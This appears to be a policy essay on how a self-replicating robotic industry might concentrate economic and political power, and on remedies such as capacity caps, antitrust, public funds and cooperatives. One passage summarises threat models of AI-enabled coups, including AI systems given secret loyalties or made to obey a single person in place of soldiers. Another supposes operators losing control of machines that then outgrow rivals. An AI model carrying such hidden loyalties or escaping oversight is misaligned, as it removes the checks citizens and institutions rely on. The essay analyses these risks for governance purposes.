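Past industrial leaders often lost their lead. In Paul Bairoch's widely used estimates, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 per cent. The American firm Unimation built the first industrial robots, but Japanese makers had overtaken it by the 1980s. The German company Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008 but filed for insolvency in 2012, after Chinese competitors had driven prices down.

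These cases show how hard it is to keep an industry to oneself, but automation would change some of the conditions that made it hard. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in their 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that poor countries have caught up by importing equipment and techniques that made their underused workers more productive. If machines can replace workers, this advantage disappears and each country's income depends mainly on the capital it already has. The essay also gives a reason to expect factories to spread. If capital returns 5 per cent a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries who sends all new investment to one of them needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. Factories could therefore spread quickly to new countries while the same few people continued to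 own them, so a fair distribution of factories between countries would not guarantee that ownership was fairly distributed.

Leaks may become rarer as well. Davidson's examples of imitation include DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on American training methods. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that once AIs do the research, no human employees will know the secrets and nobody will be able to plant a human spy among the researchers. This argument is reasonable for software but poor for machines, because a buyer can take a robot apart, and a manufacturer could prevent that only by not selling any.

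Diminishing returns could also slow a leader, because it would use the best ore and the cheapest sites first. Once it reached the limits of its technology, others could catch up. Forethought suggests a leader might avoid this by claiming energy and materials in space while still ahead. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, no country's share would rise, but a temporary lead could become permanent.

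A company's lead would face a more immediate check, because its factories stand on the territory of a state with courts, tax collectors and an army. The government could break up the company, nationalise it or cut its power supply. Between states, nuclear weapons limit the advantage of having more factories, because a country with a tenth of its rival's capacity may still be able to destroy the rival's cities. But a state with a large enough lead might be able to build defences against those weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind might attack while it still can. Existing armed forces may therefore prevent one actor from gaining control, but they also make any attempt more dangerous for everyone.

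### Governments that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

If capacity gathered in few hands, the political consequences would depend on whether the people who held it still needed anyone else. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. A state with automated factories and weapons would not need them for either. He adds that rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and suggests that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

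*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes a similar comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which illustrates Binder's point better because it shows that people can be looked after without being able to remove their rulers.

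Political scientists disagree about how much oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other factors. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced demands for a say in government. They could also pay for larger security forces. And their countries could become rich without many people moving into jobs where workers tend to organise.

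Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mistake other differences between countries for effects of oil. Their *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800. It found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (2014), by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, re-examined the same data and concluded that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit.

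The later finding is more useful for automated industry because it suggests that the effect depends on who receives the income. It also fits Norway, which was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil money seems to help existing autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into autocracies.

The comparison with oil states could understate the danger, though. Oil states still need soldiers and police, and most need foreign engineers and buyers. A fully automated state might need none of these. Research on oil states mostly examines what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers, so it provides little evidence about a government that has also stopped needing soldiers.

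Soldiers can obstruct a coup by refusing orders. In August 1991, a Soviet coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard in three ways. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later uses, including military ones. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade or hack. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company at the technological frontier might build a new robotic army instead of taking over an existing one. This would depend directly on machine replication, and it would be hard to hide while robotic industry took a year or more to double.

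### A slower loss of control

Ordinary people could also lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments broadly serve human interests. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If machines did the work, most people would lose the wages that fund their spending and could no longer threaten to withhold their labour.

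Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would then keep the process going. Firms that insisted on human control would lose to firms that did not, and the winners could use their profits to influence law and public opinion. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In a worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because automated industry outbids them. Replacing farms with mines and solar panels that are more profitable for their owners could be enough to crowd people out.

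In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but almost none that would slow it. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, vote for restrictions or resist before the machines arrive, and their expectations could change what companies build. This is a fair criticism of the idea that society would go along without resisting. But resistance works best while workers can still stop production, so its effect depends heavily on whether it comes before or after automation.

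Trammell and Patel argue that if production were fully automated, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more machines made workers scarcer by comparison and so raised wages, but full automation would end this effect. They note that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and that ownership of public company shares is more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American income before redistribution and over 0.9 for share ownership.

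Private companies may widen the gap further. Their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000, and small investors can't easily buy into them. If robot makers stayed private while they grew, most people couldn't own part of the industry until its fastest growth was over. Albrecht (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026) objects that the essay combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether the rich really earn more. The prediction of ever-growing inequality holds only if several of these questions have particular answers, although a single large jump in inequality would require only full automation and today's pattern of ownership.

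Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely. That would be an ugly basis for political equality, and a government with robots that obey it might suppress such threats more easily than it could replace a striking workforce. They also argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep large fortunes to encourage hard work.

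## How could one actor's share of capacity be limited?

Competition law is governments' main existing tool against concentrated industry. It restricts mergers and some kinds of conduct, but it rarely stops a company from growing large by building its own factories, which is how a self-sustaining industry would grow. The alternative is a capacity cap, which limits the amount or share of productive capacity that one actor may own or control. Texas has applied one to power stations since it opened its electricity market to competition in 2002.

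### What competition law restricts

Merger control applies when one company buys another. In the United States and the European Union, companies must report large deals in advance, and the authorities can try to block them. Under American guidelines from 2023, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it gives one firm more than 30 per cent of a market and makes the market noticeably more concentrated. Amazon dropped its planned purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the European Commission objected that Amazon could disadvantage rival vacuums in its online shop. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and planned for its main Chinese manufacturer to take it over, so stopping a merger doesn't guarantee that the target survives as an independent competitor.

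These rules fit a self-sustaining industry poorly. The EU decides which mergers to review mainly by turnover, and a company whose machines mostly build more machines might have very little turnover. It could also double in size without buying another company. American banking law has the same gap. A bank generally may not buy another if the deal would give it more than 10 per cent of national deposits, but it may pass 10 per cent by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase has.

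Two other rules deal with firms that are already dominant. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market or attempt to. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, for example by charging unfair prices, restricting output or forcing customers to buy one product with another. European courts usually presume that a firm with half of a market is dominant. Neither rule makes dominance itself illegal. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* that American agencies care about a firm's monopoly only to the extent that its actions may affect competition.

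### Alcoa and growth from within

American law came closest to treating growth itself as an offence in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case because the Supreme Court could not find six justices free to take part.

Patents protected the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) until 1909, and in 1940 it was still the only American producer of new aluminium. Between 1912 and 1934 it went from two plants to five and raised its output from under 42 million pounds a year to about 327 million. Judge Learned Hand was willing to assume that it had behaved honestly after 1912. But he wrote that nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field", and that he could think of no more effective way to keep competitors out. Alcoa's modest profits, about 10 per cent a year, were no defence.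 Hand concluded that Congress had wanted to preserve small producers for their own sake, even at some cost.

Alcoa's share of the market depended on what the court counted. It was about 33 per cent if the court included recycled metal and excluded the metal Alcoa used in its own products, about 64 per cent if it included both, and over 90 per cent if it included Alcoa's own use but excluded recycled metal. Hand chose the last figure, reasoning that Alcoa had originally made most of the recycled metal and could foresee its return to the market. He thought 90 per cent was clearly a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and 33 per cent was too little. Anyone measuring a robot maker's share would similarly have to decide whether to count refurbished robots.

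The case also took nearly eight years, from the government's suit in April 1937 to its win on appeal in March 1945. The delay was tolerable because Alcoa's output had taken more than seven years to double, but an industry that doubled every year would have grown more than 200-fold before the ruling.

Later decisions narrowed the rule. In *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), the Second Circuit said that litigants could find nearly anything they wanted in its Alcoa opinion. It held that a firm with a lawful monopoly may build "a large and efficient factory", because the savings come from its size and not from power over the market. The firm may not use that power to strengthen its monopoly or to gain an advantage in a second market. The Supreme Court has since limited the ban on gaining an advantage in a second market to cases where there is a real danger that the firm will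 monopolise that market too. A dominant robot maker could therefore probably use some of its power to gain an advantage in steel without breaking Section 2.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, considered a plan by DuPont that was very like Alcoa's. DuPont could make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, more cheaply than its rivals, and in 1972 it decided to build enough capacity to capture all the expected growth in demand. The commission's lawyers argued that the plan made sense only if it led to a monopoly, and that DuPont should have grown less aggressively or licensed its process to others. The FTC (1980) dismissed the complaint, finding that efficiency and the demand forecasts justified the new plant's size and that forbidding it would penalise DuPont for having better technology. It considered Alcoa's case different because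 Alcoa already had 90 per cent of the market and had expanded repeatedly over many years. The commissioners also cited a ruling that let a supermarket chain build a dairy able to supply more than a fifth of local demand.

In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a monopoly is lawful unless it involves anticompetitive conduct, and that the hope of monopoly profits encourages innovation. An American company that doubled its robots every year because it had the best process would therefore probably be acting lawfully. The court also held that competition law adds little where a regulator already polices competition. A company with a replication licence could use that argument to get competition cases against it dismissed, so a licensing law would be safer if it contained its own limit on size.

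### A company that sells almost nothing

Suppose a company builds 900 of the 1,000 robots made in a country each year and keeps them all, while its rivals sell the other 100. It makes 90 per cent of the robots but has no share of robot sales. Hand's reasoning would only partly solve this problem. He counted the metal Alcoa used itself because Alcoa made it into pans and cables for sale, which reduced other firms' need for metal. A company whose robots mined ore, smelted it and built more robots might sell nothing that displaced other firms' sales until it stopped growing. Prosecutors could instead look at what the company buys, since a dominant buyer can also break the law, but a company with high closure buys little.

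Spare capacity, another familiar warning sign, would be missing. Economists suspect a dominant firm of deterring new competitors if it keeps spare capacity that it could use to flood the market. The FTC looked for such capacity at DuPont and found none. In a self-sustaining industry, the owner would never need to leave machines idle. It could have them build more machines until a rival appeared, then switch them to making goods for sale.

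### What a cap could limit

A cap on physical capacity does not depend on sales. The Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* bars a power generation company from owning and controlling more than 20 per cent of the generating capacity that is located in a region or able to supply it. The total includes plants that a company runs for its own use and plants due to start supplying the grid within 12 months. In a robotic industry that doubled every year, a rule that counted capacity due within 12 months would measure a company at about twice its present size. Generators in Texas also need approval for a merger that would take them above 10 per cent, according to the text on the legal website FindLaw.

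*Plan A* proposes a ceiling of 80 million robots in the United States, but that would limit a country rather than a company. The other designs compared here are borrowed from electricity regulation, competition law and taxation.

A share cap has a consequence that is easy to miss. If an actor has capacity x, everyone else together has O, and the cap is s, then x/(x + O) may not exceed s. Rearranging gives

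x ≤ s/(1 − s) × O.

Under a 25 per cent cap, an actor may have at most a third as much capacity as everyone else combined, and under a 20 per cent cap, at most a quarter as much. In 2023 the Texas Legislature considered a bill to raise the state's limit from 20 to 25 per cent, which would have let a company already at the limit grow by a third while its rivals' capacity stayed the same.

If the other owners stop growing, a share cap soon stops the leader too. Under a 25 per cent cap, an actor with 100 of the world's 1,000 machines could grow to 300 while the others stayed at 900, which would take about 19 months if it doubled every year. It could then grow only as fast as the other owners. It could keep its factories busy by selling machines to them, as long as it kept no more than one in four of those it built. A share cap can spread capacity as well as limit it, if the other owners can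 afford the machines and know how to use them.

A cap on each owner's share of capacity can let a slow owner block everyone else. Under a 25 per cent cap, four equal owners can expand only if they all do. If there are five equal owners and two refuse to grow, the other three can double their capacity and then must stop. The cap should therefore be well above an equal share, or the regulator should be able to relax it when an owner refuses to expand.

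The table compares several designs for a limit, using the actor with 100 machines. Without a limit, its number of machines would double every year. The other owners keep 900 machines throughout, plus any that the actor has to sell them.

| Limit on the actor | Its share after five years | Its share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Ceiling of 500 machines | 36 per cent | 36 per cent |
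| Share cap of 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Growth of at most 20 per cent a year | 22 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Yearly levy worth a tenth of its machines | 73 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Forced sale down to 25 per cent in year five only | 25 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Separate ownership of the AI | 78 per cent | 99 per cent |

An absolute ceiling is the easiest limit to check, because the regulator doesn't need to know anything about the other owners. But the right number changes as the industry grows. A ceiling of 500 machines allows one owner more than a third of the total here, but would allow only 5 per cent in an industry of 10,000 machines.

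A growth limit allows more time to decide how capacity should be distributed, but doesn't settle the question. If every owner grows at the same maximum rate, an owner with 60 per cent of capacity keeps that share. A limit that was stricter for larger owners would be better. If the owner with 60 per cent could grow by only 10 per cent a year while its rivals grew by 50 per cent, its share would fall to 25 per cent in just under five years.

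Levies look weak because the returns are so high. When machines can double themselves in a year, a levy of a tenth of their value lengthens the doubling time only from 12 months to 13. To stop growth, the levy would have to take everything the machines produced. The levy could rise to that level as an owner's share of capacity rose. An unusually efficient owner could then pay to grow a little further, and an owner who wanted control more than profit would also pay.

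Forced divestiture, in which a company must sell part of itself, has a mixed history. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a settlement. But the government pursued IBM from 1969 to 1982 and then dropped the case. An automated company might be easier to divide than an ordinary one, because each part could have a full copy of the software, while experienced staff can work for only one side. But the remaining company can regain its share, which in the table is back at 91 per cent five years after the sale.

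A regulator could also require an owner to sell time on its machines. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Capacity Auction*, large electric utilities had to auction rights to at least 15 per cent of their capacity for up to five years. A company that bought time on another company's robots could use them to build its own, so even a temporary auction might create lasting competitors.

If robots and the AI that runs them had to come from separate companies, the two would have to cooperate to use the robots, though this would not limit the number of machines. Under Section 39.157 of the Texas Utilities Code, a generating company may not own power lines except those it needs to connect its plants. The same law lets it have a sister company that owns power lines, so a similar rule for robots would have to separate the parent companies too.

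Robot factories would also need to be able to change AI supplier. Zhang points out that a factory's AI agents build up a memory of past faults, reliable suppliers and customers' habits, and that nobody has settled who owns this memory or how it moves to a new system. If the AI supplier kept it, a legally independent factory might still depend on that supplier in practice. Separating robot makers from AI suppliers also has a drawback, because robot makers improve their AI with data from their own machines, and this is easier for a company that makes both.

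A share cap combined with a growth limit seems the most promising arrangement. The cap prevents dominance, and the growth limit keeps an owner from far exceeding the cap while officials are still measuring capacity. The weakness of both is that someone has to decide which machines belong to whom.

### Getting round a cap

The simplest way to evade a cap is to divide machines among subsidiaries, which Texas prevents by counting affiliated companies together. Leasing is harder to deal with. The Texas cap applies to capacity that a company owns and controls, so an owner of 40 per cent of the power stations could lease half of them to an independent operator and argue that only 20 per cent counted. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1190* proposed replacing "and" with "or", which would have counted the leased plants against both companies, but the law still has the original wording.

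A company can stay under an overall cap while dominating an important place or product. In the 2000s, TXU controlled about 40 per cent of generation in North Texas and 45 per cent in West Texas, although the cap for the whole region was 20 per cent. Electricity Forum's *Bill aims to deter monopoly-like control* describes a proposal to apply the cap within each zone. Similarly, an owner with a tenth of all industrial capacity might have most of the machine tools. Separate caps for a few essential goods would address this.

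Beneficial-ownership rules require a company to name the individuals who ultimately own or control it, even through several layers of other companies. Without owning most of a company's capital, a person can still control it. For example, someone who owns 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of a robot maker controls the robot maker with about 26 per cent of its capital. If the same person does this with five robot makers, each with 20 per cent of capacity, that person controls the whole industry even though every company complies with a 25 per cent cap on capacity.

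Existing registers of company ownership would reveal only some of these cases. Governments created them mainly to stop money laundering, and many require disclosure only above a holding of about 25 per cent, so five relatives who each own 20 per cent of a company might not appear. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal requirement to report their owners. Enforcing a cap on robotic capacity would require a lower disclosure threshold and a duty to report agreements to vote together.

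One supplier may control the software that several companies use without appearing in their share registers. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of its policy. Competition law can sometimes deal with shared software directly. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, for using their confidential data to keep rents high. But that case concerned prices, and companies that let one supplier direct their robots might never discuss prices.

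A regulator could count a robot towards the share of anyone who can direct it, change its software or stop it. To test whether an AI supplier has this kind of control over a factory, an inspector could disconnect the factory from the supplier for a week. If the factory stopped, its capacity would count towards the supplier's share as well as the owner's. Shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent because some capacity would be counted more than once, but this errs on the side of caution.

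### When the owner is a government

A cap on firms usually doesn't apply to the government. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service was part of the federal government and therefore not subject to the Sherman Act. The Public Utility Commission of Texas requires city-owned utilities and river authorities to report their generating capacity, but the state's cap applies only to power generation companies.

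European law goes somewhat further. The EU treaty applies competition rules to state-owned companies, with exceptions for public services. In 2016, the European Commission reviewed a joint venture between France's EDF and a Chinese nuclear company. It counted the Chinese company together with China's other state-owned energy companies, because the Chinese state could coordinate them. The same approach would treat four state-owned robot makers with 25 per cent of capacity each as one actor with 100 per cent. A foreign regulator could then refuse to let them buy companies on its territory, but it couldn't make the Chinese government sell its factories at home.

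Private ownership doesn't limit a government's share of capacity if the government can command the owners. The US Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of others. A cap on each firm's share could even strengthen a government, because no company would be large enough to resist it. Limits on the government itself would have to come from agreements with other states or from its own constitution, which could give parliament a vote on emergency orders or divide public factories between national and regional authorities.

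### One supervised project or many owners

Having fewer operators makes supervision easier. Sixty inspectors can maintain a permanent presence at one operator's main sites, but dividing them among twenty operators leaves only three for each. If each operator has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of its machines or deliberately breaking its licence, the annual chance of at least one such failure is 1 per cent with one operator and 18 per cent with twenty.

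This is the main argument for a single supervised project. The project could also stop for a safety check without falling behind a domestic competitor, and the few people who best understand the machines could all work on the same safeguards. With many owners, each has a reason to hurry, and much of the risk depends on the most careless one.

But if twenty owners each had a twentieth of the machines, each failure would involve only 5 per cent of capacity, while a failure of the single project would involve all of it. The expected share of machines affected each year is 1 per cent in both cases, but with many owners the other 95 per cent of capacity would still be available to deal with the problem. That advantage disappears if a small failure can grow unchecked. If a rogue owner with 5 per cent of capacity doubled its machines every year while the law held everyone else to 20 per cent growth,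 it would overtake all the others combined in less than six years. The law would therefore need to let the others expand faster in an emergency, and governments would need a way to stop the rogue's machines.

A single project to build robotic industry would be hard to supervise, because inspectors would have no other operator to compare it with and there would be no rival with a reason to report its faults. Whoever controlled the project would control the whole industry. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a similar merger of the leading AI projects. They argue that one project would end races between Western companies but might make China race harder, and that it would remove important checks on power. The argument about power applies at least as strongly to robots, because factories can produce weapons directly.

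Several owners under one inspectorate therefore seem preferable once the industry is large. Governments can hire more inspectors if they have too few, but they may be unable to take power back from a project that no longer needs them. A single project is easier to justify at the start, when a seed is small, its faults are unknown and it gives its operator little power. The operator might later refuse to divide the project, so its founding law would have to name a date or size at which independent owners receive part of the machines.

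During the Second World War the American government built many new aluminium plants and had Alcoa run most of them. After the war it sold or leased plants to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, and Alcoa's share of American capacity fell to about half. In 1950 a court declined to break up Alcoa's own business. The government could create competitors without a break-up because it already owned the new plants.

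## Who should own the machines and receive what they produce?

A cap on ownership divides machines among several owners but gives nothing to people who own none. A government that wants everyone to benefit has to decide whether to share out control of the machines, ownership that brings income, or output such as food, houses and electricity. The people who control the machines can be different from those who own them or receive their output.

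Suppose a country of 1,000 adults has one company, which owns 1,000 robots. Every adult, including the founder, holds one share and receives the same income, but only the founder's share carries votes. The founder can cut the dividend to zero and have every robot build more robots, or pay a large dividend while the robots make only weapons, leaving people with money but little to buy. Snap, Snapchat's owner, sold non-voting shares to the public in 2017, so such shares are legal and investors accept them.

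| Proposal | Who controls the machines | Who can stop the public's income |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and cash payments | Private owners | The legislature |
| Public fund that owns shares | Company managers, and the fund if it votes | The legislature, or managers who pay no dividend |
| Capital for every citizen | Shareholders, if their shares carry votes | Managers, or citizens who sell |
| Firms' promises to share windfalls | The firm | The firm, unless a court enforces the promise |
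| State ownership | The government | The government |
| Cooperatives and commons | Members | Members, by vote |

### Taxes and cash payments

Under a tax, private owners keep the machines and the government pays out part of the income from them. In February 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot that replaces a worker much as the government had taxed the worker, and the European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same month. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles used a model to find that a government should tax robots only until the people who trained for routine jobs have retired. The tax protects those workers' wages but reduces production.

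A tax on all income from capital would suit an automated industry better than a tax on robots, because owners couldn't avoid it by replacing robots with automated furnaces or driverless carts. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, which is 13 per cent of GDP and nearly four fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. If automation raised output fivefold, the same payment would cost less than 3 per cent of GDP.

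Collecting the money may be harder than affording the payments, since companies can move their factories or profits. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals at 15 per cent or more, but in January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from the main rules. Cash payments also leave people with no machines of their own to fall back on if the owners become strong enough to refuse the tax.

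### A public fund that owns shares

A fund gives the public ownership of part of the industry rather than only a claim on the government's budget. Alaska and Norway have each built such a fund with oil money.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund is now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident. Almost everyone who has lived in the state for a year, including children, receives an equal dividend. The dividend was $1,000 in 1982, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, when $1,000 bought less than a third of what it had in 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, although more people worked part-time. That is reassuring about small payments,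 but it doesn't show how people would respond to an income large enough to live on.

In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the constitution protects the fund's capital but that the legislature must approve dividends each year. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, but they had no property right to the money.

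Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. It pays no dividends to individuals. The government may spend the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3 per cent a year after inflation, or roughly $10,000 per person. The fund is designed to earn income without control, so it may hold at most 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. This limit keeps Norwegian politicians from running foreign companies, but a robot fund with the same limit couldn't stop an owner from misusing the machines.

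Oil states started with a natural resource to sell, whereas a robot fund would first need to acquire shares. It could buy them with tax money, but if it waited until the industry was large, it would pay a very high price. The alternative is to collect a tax in shares. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in a 2021 essay that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, for distribution to all adult citizens.

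Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's trade unions, had suggested a stronger version in the 1970s. Companies would issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year to funds that the unions ran. If a company earns r on its capital and reinvests everything, the fund gains this share of the whole company each year from the other owners' part:

d = 0.2r / (1 + r).

If the other owners' stake shrinks by a fraction d each year, they keep (1 − d)^t of it after t years. At a return of 10 per cent, the fund needs about 38 years to own half the company. At 100 per cent, the return in an industry that doubles yearly, it needs less than seven years. The company can still reinvest all its profits, because it gives the fund shares rather than machines.

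Swedish employers organised large protests against the plan, mostly because it would eventually have given the unions control of most of Swedish industry. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished it. Splitting the shares among several funds with separately elected boards would reduce the danger of one group gaining that much control, but would not remove it.

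### Capital for every citizen

Another approach gives shares or money directly to individuals. Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 paying everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from 50, as compensation for the loss of their natural inheritance in land. In 1999 the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving each young American $80,000. That sum, unadjusted for inflation, would cost a little over 1 per cent of GDP a year at today's population. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028.

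The economist Richard Freeman argues in *Who owns the robots rules the world* that workers need to own part of the machines that replace them, so that they can earn more from capital than from work. His later paper, *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work*, reviews policies to expand employee ownership. These policies suit a factory that is still replacing its workers. A self-sustaining industry would have almost no employees, so employee ownership would leave out nearly everyone and the shares would have to go to citizens instead.

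Citizens who are given shares may also sell them. Russia gave its people vouchers for shares in state companies from 1992, and many sold them cheaply or entrusted them to investment funds that collapsed. A few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Banning sales prevents this but can leave people born later without shares. When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it gave those alive at the time shares in new Native corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. It later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Alaska Natives still own the corporations, but children born after the settlement had no right to new shares and often had to wait to inherit them.

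Fast growth would widen the gap between generations. If robots doubled every two years, someone who kept an original share and reinvested its income would have 32 times as much after ten years. A child born then would need a grant 32 times as large as the original share to have an equal holding. Endowments would therefore have to grow with the industry, which would require a continuing tax or a levy in shares.

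### Promises made before the windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A company might agree while such profits are unlikely, because it would expect to pay little and its reputation would improve at once. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 5 per cent of today's world output would owe about $950 billion a year, or roughly $115 for each person on Earth.

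If a company promises to share its gains from robots, tying the promise to productive capacity would work better than tying it to profit, because a company whose machines only built more machines might report very little profit. The promise could require the company to hand over working machines.

Companies can also change their promises. OpenAI said in 2019 that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything more going to its non-profit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the limit and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares. That stake may prove very valuable, but it isn't what OpenAI first promised. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be stronger, provided the courts still had power over so large a company.

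### State ownership

A state that owned the robots could set their output directly and would not need to tax anyone. It could build the first factories itself, which would cost less than buying out private owners later. It could also supply goods such as housing and electricity for free.

But public ownership doesn't guarantee public income. China's state-owned companies paid no regular dividends to the government from 1994 to 2007 and kept their profits for investment. A government racing rivals would also have reason to reinvest everything. State ownership also combines control, income and output in one organisation, and the evidence from oil states suggests that rulers with their own income can ignore their people.

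In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) considers state ownership with a basic income the strongest rival to his own proposal for decentralised ownership. He accepts that it might provide the same goods with more power to enforce the rules. But he objects that even a democratic state would be a single owner that someone could capture and nobody could leave. He would still use state ownership where cooperatives or federations could not do the job as well.

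### Cooperatives and commons

The members of a cooperative own the business and usually have one vote each. Asian Robotics Review's *The Coherence Crisis* (2026), a British white paper, proposes a national federation of cooperatives that would buy robots together and share software. It reports that only about 4 per cent of Britain's small and medium-sized firms have adopted automation, compared with 28 per cent of large ones. Shared software could matter as much as cheaper robots, because each big robot manufacturer uses its own programming language, and a cooperative that depends on one manufacturer's software doesn't fully control its machines.

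A commons is a resource that a community governs by shared rules. Pieri's proposal for a Robotic Commons would extend this kind of ownership to robots. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, monitoring and penalties that start small. Unlike a fishing village, 200 households that own 20 robots must also decide how much of the robots' time to spend on the households' needs and how much on making more robots.

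Garrido-Merchán's proposal is the most detailed. He is an anarchist in the sense that he wants no one to dominate anyone else, but he would keep the democratic state. He divides the economy into six layers: energy, manufacturing, food, communication, knowledge and governance. He would require each layer to have at least two systems that can each work independently, and he would forbid operators from withholding the data, keys or hardware that people need to switch between them.

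The manufacturing layer requires that communities be able to make at least repair parts, building components, farm tools, sensors and small machines locally. They would use open designs and standard materials, with more than one supplier for each. The proposal's examples include more than 2,500 small public workshops, known as fab labs. Such a workshop could keep a tractor running if the tractor's manufacturer refused to help. But it couldn't make bearings, motors or chips at scale, so it would give a community time and some bargaining power, though not the ability to replicate its machines.

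He proposes different rules for scarce and abundant goods. Goods that cost almost nothing to produce would be free to members according to need, within an ecological limit. Scarce goods would have prices that cover their costs but pay nothing to owners, and everyone would receive enough to live on regardless of what they contributed. He admits that nobody has worked out who would decide which goods count as scarce. Because prices would only cover costs, members would also have to fund new factories some other way.

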